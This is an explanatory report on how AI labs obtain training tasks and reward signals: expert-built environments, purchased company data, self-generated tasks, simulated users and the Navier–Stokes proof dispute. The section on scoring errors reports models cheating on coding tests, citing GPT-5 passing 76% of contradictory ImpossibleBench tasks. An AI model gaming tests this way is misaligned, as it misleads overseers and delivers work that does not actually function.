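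Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important sign of quality in a training environment, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to achieve. A second expert should solve the task without seeing the answer. If the files lack a document the task requires, such as a plumber's invoice, every attempt will fail, and the lab can't tell whether the task is impossible or just hard.

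Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts at a task. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including a success, and a batch of 128 has about a 92% chance. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a lab may discard the task. Purchased tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve, much as old conversations with users do.

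One copy of an accounting program could support hundreds of tasks with different months, businesses and faults, but only if the copy works properly. A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many suppliers have AI hastily write buggy imitations of websites that are useless for training.

### Suppliers, wages and prices

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents seen by The Information. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and agents. Annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June, four months after it passed $1 billion, according to Dagens PS. About two thirds of the revenue goes to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's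 *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026).

Figures for its rivals come from Dataconomy (2025), Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers*, Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* and other reports. They cover different periods, and some are outside estimates.

| Supplier | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | $1.2 billion in 2024 | Dataconomy |
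| Scale | More than $1.4 billion in 2024 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion, annualised | The Information |
| Snorkel | More than $350 million, annualised, September 2026 | Reuters |
| micro1 | $300 million, annualised, April 2026 | Sacra |
| Turing | $300 million in 2024 | Sacra |

Scale has since lost much of this business. After Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, several labs mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see which data they needed most.

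Mercor pays experts an average of $111 an hour, according to Dagens PS. Mercor advertises hourly rates of $110–250 for doctors, $60–150 for lawyers and $60–180 for finance specialists. The average AI trainer industry-wide earns $31 an hour. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says labs want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply.

One founder told Barber and Denain that the hard part was managing experts and checking their work, not finding them. Some contractors may have a chatbot do the job. Pay rules and tight deadlines could make this worse by giving experts a reason to skip the last check. A contractor interviewed in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that a lab sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and that she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that overran.

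Most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Barber and Denain, though an especially complex software task can cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a program like Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. If a lab doesn't buy exclusive rights, its rivals can train on the same tasks, so purchased data may help every lab without giving any of them a lead.

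In September 2025, The Information reported in *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Developing AI ‘Co-Workers’* that Anthropic had discussed spending about $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain give the figure as more than $1 billion, and Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, as up to $1 billion. Anthropic may not have spent that much. Wing VC estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that it spends only tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, though that excludes other fields. Even $1 billion would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing power for research in 2026.

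### Records of real companies

An expert who invents a task may make it tidier than real work. Some suppliers therefore buy companies' records and build tasks from them. SimpleClosure, which helps failed startups shut down, arranged nearly 100 sales of emails, Slack messages, documents and code in about a year, for $10,000 to $100,000 each, according to Jacobs.

Code is the easiest of these to turn into tasks. A supplier can take an old bug fix, restore the bug, and score new attempts with the tests that came with the fix. Kourabi and Patel report that SWE-rebench, a public project, applied this method to 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub and got 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in 20. They think labs now buy defunct startups just to get private code for the same purpose.

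In a much larger purchase, Google won a bankruptcy judge's approval in November 2026 to pay $10 million for the employee data of Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May. The data include an estimated 100 million emails, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). The sale excludes passengers' records, and Google agreed to leave out employees' medical and disciplinary files after the flight attendants' union objected. An outside firm will remove names but keep the links between emails, IT tickets and code changes, according to HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI*. With those links, a lab could give a model an email reporting a broken check-in system and compare the model's solution with how Spirit's engineers fixed it.

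Companies that are still in business sell their records too. The Paris startup OOAK pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal for emails, chats, documents and code, according to Dina (2026), in *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate*. OOAK can link an order for stock to the record of whether the goods reached the warehouse, so a lab can score an agent against what happened later. The training company micro1 plans to spend $1 billion on company data within a year and wants records of "exceptions that require judgment", according to Constantin (2026), in *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi*.

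Such records come from people at work, so they contain real goals and confusion. But they show only what followed from the decisions those people made. If an agent sends a supplier a firmer email than the employee did, the records don't show how the supplier would have replied.

### Ten thousand tasks, bought or extracted

To see whether a lab would save money by getting such tasks from its users instead, suppose it wants 10,000 office tasks, all reliable enough to train on. If Mercor's average of $111 an hour is two thirds of what the lab pays, an hour of expert time costs the lab about $167. The hours in the table are assumptions.

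| Work per finished task | Commissioned from experts | Extracted from user logs |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unsuitable requests | None | 1.25 hours (five candidates at 15 minutes each) |
| Preparing the request, files and rubric | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| Second expert solves it unaided | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Checking the scoring | 0.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| Total | 5 hours | 5.25 hours |
| Labour for 10,000 tasks | $8.4 million | $8.8 million |

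The user has already written the request, which saves an hour, but the expert still has to reconstruct missing files, remove private details and write the rubric. The lab would also need software to find the 50,000 candidates. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a suitable task, the software must process 500 million conversations. Anthropic paid $49 per 100,000 conversations to run Clio. At that rate, the search adds about $245,000 and brings the total for user logs to $9.0 million.

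Most of the money on either route pays experts to check that the task and its scoring are sound. Using logs is cheaper only if more than about 28% of the candidates are usable. The log route costs $7.6 million if half are usable and $16 million if only one in 20 is. Both routes also need simulated software. If each copied program supports 500 tasks, the lab needs 20 programs, which cost between $400,000 and $6 million in total.

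Experts could also deliver quickly. At five hours per task, 500 people working 20 hours a week would finish in five weeks.

Training on the tasks may cost more than buying them. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize estimated that a typical attempt at a frontier task uses about 100,000 tokens and expected this to grow fivefold within a year. At $15 per million tokens, a 500,000-token attempt costs $7.50, so 320 attempts at one task cost $2,400. Training on 10,000 tasks would then cost $24 million, nearly three times the price of the experts' work. Mechanize sells expensive tasks and uses a retail price for computing, so the estimate is probably too high. But a lab that saved $300 by buying a task with a faulty answer would still waste most of what it spent on training with that task.

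### Do purchased tasks make models more capable?

Practice on checkable tasks clearly helps models with programming. Du and colleagues' system and Cursor's Composer 2 both improved on coding benchmarks after training in simulated environments, though neither result isolates the effect of tasks bought from a supplier.

Evidence about other professional work is less direct. OpenAI's benchmark for such work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), uses tasks from 44 occupations, including filing a tax return and preparing slides for a client. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues found that leading models were improving roughly linearly and approaching experts' quality. By January 2026, according to Kourabi and Patel, GPT-5.2's work tied with or beat the professional's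 about 71% of the time.

Models became better at realistic professional tasks while labs were spending heavily on expert data. The labs also had more computing power and user data by then, and GDPval can't separate the effects of these three inputs. High scores may also overstate the ability of models that have trained on purchased tasks, because labs hire the same kinds of experts to write both training tasks and benchmarks.

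Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so post-training and more reinforcement learning must have produced 18 months of gains. If that is right, larger pre-training runs can't explain the progress, though computing power and several kinds of data still could. They believe, though they offer no measurement, that purchased environments helped two Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, a great deal.

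How far the skills transfer is even less certain. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities than some other tasks do. To test transfer in office work, a lab could train one copy of a model on purchased accounting tasks and another on an equal amount of unrelated practice. It could then compare the two on the books of an unfamiliar company and on a different job, such as handling insurance claims.

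If training on accounting tasks improved only accounting, a lab would have to buy tasks for every occupation. Foody (2026) counts more than 800 occupations in the United States in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. At $8.4 million for 10,000 tasks per occupation, covering all of them would cost about $6.7 billion, and Mechanize's estimate implies another $19 billion for computing. The richest labs could pay that over several years, and they would need far fewer tasks if training on one occupation greatly improved performance in others.

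### What experts can and cannot supply

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor write that "it's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." In the accounting task, the owner asks for exactly what the rubric rewards. A real owner might say only that she needs March sorted out for the bank, and not think to mention that she is applying for a loan. A good accountant would ask what the bank needs it for. An expert can write a vague request, but to score the answers he has to decide what the owner meant. The model can then learn his guess instead of learning to find out what the owner wants.

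A lab can have another model play the user, though Jackson and colleagues warn that this always introduces errors. Li and colleagues found that simulated users also tend to give much more usable feedback than real ones.

Data on consequences is hard to buy because consequences take time to appear. A contractor who grades the summary in a loan application won't find out if the bank refuses the loan six weeks later because the summary was confusing. A lab could pay a few hundred shops to use its agent for half a year and report what happened. That would provide data on real goals and consequences without a public release, but only in the trades the lab had thought to include.

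Suppliers may tell labs which trades to include, because they also work for ordinary businesses. Foody says what Mercor learns from companies about their work improves what it sells to labs, and vice versa. A lab with no customers can therefore buy some knowledge of what customers need, though Mercor has an obvious interest in Foody's claim being believed.

On hard tasks, however, an expert's judgement can be much more useful than a user's. The shop's owner would probably be delighted with the false books, which include $4,165 of invented income, because the bank balance matches and her profit is higher than she expected, but an accountant would find the invented entry.

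Even experts are finding it harder to write problems that models can't solve. According to Dagens PS, Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Surge, told Fast Company that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches ChatGPT answer them in half an hour. Labs may therefore need longer and more elaborate tasks. The most complex software tasks cost $20,000 each, so 10,000 tasks at that price would cost $200 million.

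## Can models generate the training signal themselves?

A lab could avoid much of the cost of expert-written tasks if its models wrote the tasks and programs scored the models' work. This already works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the answer. There is less evidence that it works for jobs that depend on what other people want.

### Sixteen attempts at one problem

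DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a model that had only been pre-trained, then used reinforcement learning to train it on problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions and programming exercises. The training that produced this model, R1-Zero, used no examples of good reasoning, no user ratings and no reward model. A program rewarded the model for correct answers and for setting out its work in the required format.

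R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each problem. The training method, group-relative policy optimisation, compares every attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes four attempts and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. The right attempt has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If three attempts were right, each right one would have an advantage of only 0.58. A rare success on a hard problem therefore changes the model more than another success on an easy one.

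In the version of the paper published in *Nature*, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to write longer solutions and recheck its steps. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek used more readable examples and human preferences to train R1, the version it offered as a product.

R1-Zero may still have benefited indirectly from public use. DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in the base model's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which had learned partly from users.

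Researchers disagree about how much new ability this kind of training creates. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their reinforcement-trained versions on the same problems. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models did better when both had enough attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so training may mostly make rare successes common. Cursor, however, found that training Composer 2 also improved its best result over several attempts. Even if training only turned a 1% success rate into a reliable one, that would be very useful to anyone who couldn't tell which of a hundred answers was right.

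### Models that write the problems

R1-Zero still needed people to supply the problems. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Absolute Zero*, in which one model writes and solves small programming puzzles. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output, one of which is hidden. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from examples. Running the code shows whether the puzzle is valid and whether the solution is right.

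The model also earns a reward for writing puzzles of a useful difficulty:

reward for a puzzle = 1 − share of attempts that solve it

The reward is 0 if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. Otherwise, it is the fraction of attempts that fail, so a puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125.

Trained only on puzzles it wrote itself, a 7-billion-parameter coding model raised its average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on maths benchmarks. The larger gain was in maths, which the puzzles didn't cover directly. But the model came from the Qwen family, which can improve even when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised a Qwen maths model's score by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Random rewards mostly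 failed to improve other families of models. Some of the apparent learning from self-written puzzles may therefore come from drawing out skills the model already had.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to real software in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*. An agent explores a code repository, plants a bug, and weakens the tests so they no longer catch it. The same model then has to repair the code, and its only description of the bug is the original tests. Its failed repairs can become new, more complicated bugs. This training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also worked better than training on issues and tests written by people.

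These gains carried over to real tasks, since both benchmarks use problems from actual projects and describe them in ordinary language, and the agent never saw such descriptions during self-play. But it practised in repositories that people had written. The experiment shows that a lab can do without users' bug reports but still needs a large stock of human code.

### Environments built by models

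For other office work, a lab also needs an environment for the agent to work in. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, trained on about 85,000 agent tasks, many of which DeepSeek generated automatically. "Extracted" in the table means the requests came from existing material.

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
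| Software repair | 24,667 | Real | Extracted |
| Running code to solve problems | 5,908 | Real | Extracted |
| General work, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Built by models | Written by models |

For the general tasks, an agent built 1,827 small environments. For each one, it collected data, wrote tools for using the data, and created a task and a program to check the solution. It then gradually made the task harder. Trip planning suits this method because finding an itinerary that meets every condition is difficult but checking one is easy.

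To test whether the skills transferred, DeepSeek trained a copy of its model only on the general tasks. The copy improved on three outside benchmarks of tool use, two of which involve real software services. Training only on code and search didn't produce that improvement. This is good evidence that invented workplaces can teach skills that are useful elsewhere, although benchmark tasks are more clearly defined than most real work.

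Moonshot AI's 2025 training data for Kimi K2 combined more than 3,000 real software tools with over 20,000 invented ones. Models simulated the users and many of the tools' responses, and another model kept only the sessions that met a task's rubric. Kimi K2 was strong at using tools, but Moonshot also trained it in real coding environments, so the final scores don't show how much the simulations contributed.

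In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), Chen, Zhao and colleagues at Meta replaced the whole training environment with a language model. In their system, DreamGym, the model takes each of the agent's actions and generates what would happen next. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, agents trained this way did over 30% better than agents trained by the other methods tested. Agents that started training in DreamGym and finished in the real environment also outperformed agents trained only in the real environment, with less than a tenth as much real interaction.

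However, a model that simulates a shop's website may lose track of what is in the basket. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 environments as ordinary programs with databases, so an item stays in the basket until the agent removes it. Agents trained only in these environments improved on three benchmarks that the environments hadn't been built to match. This method is much cheaper than buying replicas of office software from suppliers, as labs do, but a model still has to guess what the software's users will want.

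### Collapse and how to prevent it

People often object that a model trained on model output must get worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed how this can happen. They trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the previous one. Rare material disappeared first, and errors built up. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

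The result depends on replacing the old data each time. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text, the model deteriorated only a little. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, worked out the difference for a simple statistical model. If each generation trains only on the last one's output, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If the data accumulate instead, it is at most

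original error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations, the first method multiplies the error by 10 and the second by at most 1.55. The second figure never exceeds about 1.64, no matter how many generations follow. Large language models are far more complicated, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small ones.

Filtering helps because it adds information the model didn't have. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are right, and a checker passes 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. About 97% of the remaining solutions will be right, so the next model trains on better work than the last one usually produced. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) show in *Beyond Model Collapse* that even an imperfect checker can prevent collapse if it is accurate enough. But filtering can't restore variety, so if a model never writes a problem about Hindi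 grammar, the filtered data won't contain one either.

### When the scoring is wrong

Scoring errors are a more serious problem. In the example with four attempts, suppose the program also passes one of the wrong answers. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and both passing attempts have an advantage of 1. Training then encourages the mistake as strongly as the right answer. If the program instead rejects the only right answer, all four rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing.

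Such rejections can be common even in maths, because the same answer can be written in many forms. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that rule-based checking had wrongly rejected more than 38% of the answers they examined in one large maths dataset. When they added a small language model to recheck rejected answers, the models they trained scored up to 10% better.

Incorrect solutions that pass the tests may be harder to eliminate, because a capable model searches for them. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set. A lab can hide the tests or prevent the model from changing them, but it has to anticipate how the model might cheat. Users can notice that the finished program doesn't work without having predicted how the model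 would cheat.

For much other work, no program can define success. Moonshot had Kimi K2 judge its own answers to open-ended requests against rubrics, and kept training it as a judge on problems with checkable answers, hoping this would improve its judgement elsewhere. That is plausible for judging whether an argument is consistent, but not for predicting whether customers will buy a product.

### Simulated users

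A lab can ask a model to play the user, but a model trained as an assistant tends to be too helpful in that role. It states its request clearly, answers every question and stays patient. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on the users' side of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When GPT-4o played the user in maths and coding conversations, a GPT-4o assistant solved 74.6% of the problems. The assistant solved 57.4% when the model trained on real users' messages played the user.

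The better imitation therefore depended on a record of public use. That record was ageing, because WildChat's users asked older chatbots for tasks they thought chatbots could do at the time.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the model that played the customer could shift an agent's success rate by nine percentage points. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of standard American English. A lab that trained only with simulated customers could therefore neglect some real customers without noticing.

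### A proof from an unreleased model

Mathematical results don't have to satisfy customers and can be checked strictly, so mathematics should be one of the easiest fields to advance without public use. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, seems to be an extreme example. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether the equations allow a smoothly moving fluid in three dimensions to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for the answer.

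OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that such a "blowup" can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. An unreleased model, in training since 28 August, produced the proof. About 100 agents running the model first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI gave that solution to other agents, gathered the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof 88 hours after the effort began. Their output would have cost about $6–10 million at OpenAI's public prices, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

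No customer had used this model, so it couldn't have learned from the public's reactions to its own answers. The agents improved on one another's work instead. But an unreleased model could still have learned from customers' conversations with earlier models.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model at the time, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean code ran without errors, and the mathematicians NPR interviewed generally believed the result, though they found the 166-page paper almost unreadable. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) that the code doesn't faithfully match the original paper, and that some of that paper's claims go beyond what the code proves. Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach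 to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

Even the strictest automatic check therefore covers only what someone has entered into it. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it won't consider awarding the prize until a solution has been published for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize money.

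### The drafts in Codex

Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force. They had worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and made their breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into Codex.

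Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data. When he asked again about training, he says, OpenAI didn't answer. "I do not know whether our data was used," he wrote, adding that he wasn't accusing anyone. He called for an independent investigation, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. He later told NPR there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI had known more about the pair's work than it admitted.

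OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, and says that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it conceded in its announcement that, "while unlikely", it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

The next day, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* a much firmer statement, which appears in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. OpenAI said it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system, including through training. That period would include the August breakthrough but not most of the pair's earlier work, and the statement doesn't mention Alpöge's prompts. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* attributes the conclusion to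 an internal investigation but doesn't mention the two-month limit. Neither article explains how OpenAI checked.

OpenAI's default rules on training with ChatGPT conversations also cover Codex, according to Clubic's *OpenAI accusé d’avoir doublé des chercheurs sur un problème mathématique hors norme*. The rules differ for individual and business accounts, and Live Science couldn't establish which kind Buckmaster had, so the rules don't settle the matter.

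No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on the drafts or that its agents saw them. Buckmaster is suspicious partly because, he says, almost nobody else he knew of was working on blowup with a smooth outside force, an approach he credits to the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. But two of the four official versions of the prize problem allow an outside force, and OpenAI says it tried all four. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which might have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's earlier papers.

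The Euler results also differ, because OpenAI's agents proved blowup without an outside force. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), though Buckmaster disputes this. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, but they hadn't yet released a data file others need to check the claim.

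The dates don't rule out an influence through training. OpenAI was still training the model in September and switched its agents to a newer version partway through the effort. Cursor can turn users' sessions into a new version of Composer in about five hours, so a few weeks would be long enough in principle. But OpenAI has not said that it trains its largest models on users' data anywhere near that quickly.

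OpenAI began the project on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and Altman wrote that the company was curious whether its model could do it too. OpenAI learned from the rumour where a large effort might succeed, but a lab with no customers could have heard it too.

### Why nobody can trace the contribution

De-identification removes a person's name but can leave the mathematics intact, as The Indian Express explains. A search of the cleaned data for "Buckmaster" might therefore find nothing even if his drafts were there. OpenAI could search for distinctive formulas or sentences instead. If it kept complete records and found no match, that would be strong evidence that it hadn't trained on the drafts. Outsiders can't run that search, and the law student Audrey Im argues in *The Million-Dollar Question of AI-Driven Research* (2026) that current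 law gives researchers no clear way to find out whether a lab has used their unpublished work.

Finding the drafts in the data wouldn't prove they had helped, either. Training spreads the effect of each document across a huge number of weights, alongside the effects of textbooks, published papers and other people's conversations. Vijay Keswani, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, told The Indian Express that researchers lack reliable tools to trace how a model arrived at an answer. Researchers could use the agents' 2.7 million messages to find when an idea first appeared, but not why the model produced it.

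For a direct test, OpenAI would have to train a second model without the drafts and give it the same problem. Because the agents' work depends partly on chance, one failure would prove little. Ten runs with each model would cost $120–200 million, based on NPR's estimate and not including training.

Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden, raised the same question about an earlier OpenAI result, asking the company whether his private ChatGPT sessions had contributed to it. An OpenAI researcher replied that this "did not happen", according to Notebookcheck, but Thom thinks the answer covered only direct access to his chats, not training.

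Even if OpenAI proved that it had never trained on Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts, the result wouldn't show what a lab without users could do. OpenAI's models may have learned from thousands of other conversations about mathematics, including many in which a user pointed out a mistake.

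## Do the developers with the most users have the strongest models?

Comparing developers is another way to look for users' influence if nobody can trace what they contributed to a single model. If user data were decisive, the companies with the most users should tend to have the strongest models. At the end of 2026, user numbers and model strength correspond only loosely. OpenAI has the most popular assistant but the second strongest model, while Anthropic has the strongest model and far fewer users.

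### Users and scores

Companies count users in different ways. OpenAI counts weekly ChatGPT users, of whom there are more than 1.2 billion according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google counts monthly users, and its Gemini app gained 350 million in a year to pass a billion (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Anthropic disclosed about 40 million customers when it went public in November, but one business customer may have thousands of people using Claude.

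About 3.64 billion people use Meta's apps every day, according to *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), but only a little over 10 million had set up accounts for Muse, the AI agent Meta launched in August in the United States and Canada.

The table measures capability with the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version on 27 October. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on, now make up 60% of the index. The three November places come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), and Anthropic's score comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

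| Developer | Users | Date and origin of count | Place or score on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week | December 2026, company | 2nd, 18 November |
| Google | 1 billion a month | October 2026, company | 3rd (61), 18 November |
| Anthropic | About 40 million customers | November 2026, company | 1st (65), 18 November |
| Meta | Over 10 million Muse accounts | October 2026, company | 50 or less, 27 October |
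| xAI | About 600 million a month, X and Grok combined | January 2026, company | 50 or less, 27 October |
| Moonshot | – | – | 46, 27 October |
| DeepSeek | About 82 million a week | December 2025, estimate by QuestMobile | 32, 27 October |
| ByteDance | About 155 million a week | December 2025, estimate by QuestMobile | – |

A dash means no source cited here gives a figure. The limit of 50 for Meta and xAI follows from the October results, in which OpenAI and Anthropic held the top five places and a Google model came next with 50.

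A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of developers and d is the difference between a developer's two ranks. Only the first four developers have recent counts, and even those mix weekly users, monthly users, customers and accounts. The order is OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta by users and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta by capability. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ is 0.4. A random ordering of four developers would give a ρ at least this high 37.5% of the time.

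The result also depends on what counts as a user. If everyone on Meta's apps counts, Meta moves from last to first by users and ρ falls to −0.8. Complete figures for all eight developers wouldn't help much, because with only eight cases ρ must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even a correlation that high wouldn't show that users caused the capability, since a strong model attracts users and their money pays for the next one.

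### GPT-4 came before the crowd

Changes over time are more informative. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, more than three months before ChatGPT opened to the public, according to OpenAI's system card for the model (2023). It became the strongest public model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. In OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of multiple-choice exams before training on human feedback and 74.0% after.

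ChatGPT's users had no part in GPT-4's initial training, and human feedback added almost nothing to its exam scores. But OpenAI already had users when it trained GPT-4. Developers had been using GPT-3 since 2020, and OpenAI used some of their prompts to train InstructGPT. Early ChatGPT conversations could also have influenced the final adjustments to GPT-4 in the winter of 2022–23. A large computing budget and an experienced staff are still simpler explanations for GPT-4's lead.

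ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in autumn 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). Over the same three years, Anthropic and Google caught up with OpenAI. If ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI a growing advantage, its lead should have widened. OpenAI might have fallen further behind without the added users, but they were not enough to keep it ahead. Despite ChatGPT's popularity, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows that no OpenAI model was in the top ten of Arena's overall ranking, which is based on blind votes, in late November.

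### Google's two months

Google's ranking rose faster than its number of users could have. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it seventh among developers, behind the leaders as well as Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies. On 28 October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59 points, according to Infobae's *Gemini superó los 1.000 millones de usuarios* (2026). At its average rate over the year, the Gemini app would have gained about 55 million users between those dates, or roughly 6%.

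Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, which could explain some of the jump. But Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored only 50 on the new tests the day before Carbon came out. Google already had nearly all of its user data in September, so although it may well have needed years of that data to build Carbon, something else must have changed. Computing power is an obvious candidate, given Google's capital spending of about $200 billion for the year. Carbon also took the lead while only a small group of security specialists could use it.

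### A small audience at the top

Anthropic's case suggests that a lab doesn't need a mass audience to build a strong model. Its 40 million customers are about a thirtieth of ChatGPT's weekly users. Anthropic may still have a lot of experience of real use, because its customers give Claude a lot of work. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), more than 11,900 of them each brought in at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, and they use Claude for coding, research and analysis. The kind of user may therefore matter more than the number of users, especially in programming, where a record of what someone did with the model's answer is most useful.

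But Anthropic's standard commercial terms bar it from training on business customers' content. If those customers improve Claude, they probably do so mostly by reporting faults and showing Anthropic which tasks matter. Far fewer than 40 million customers would be enough for that.

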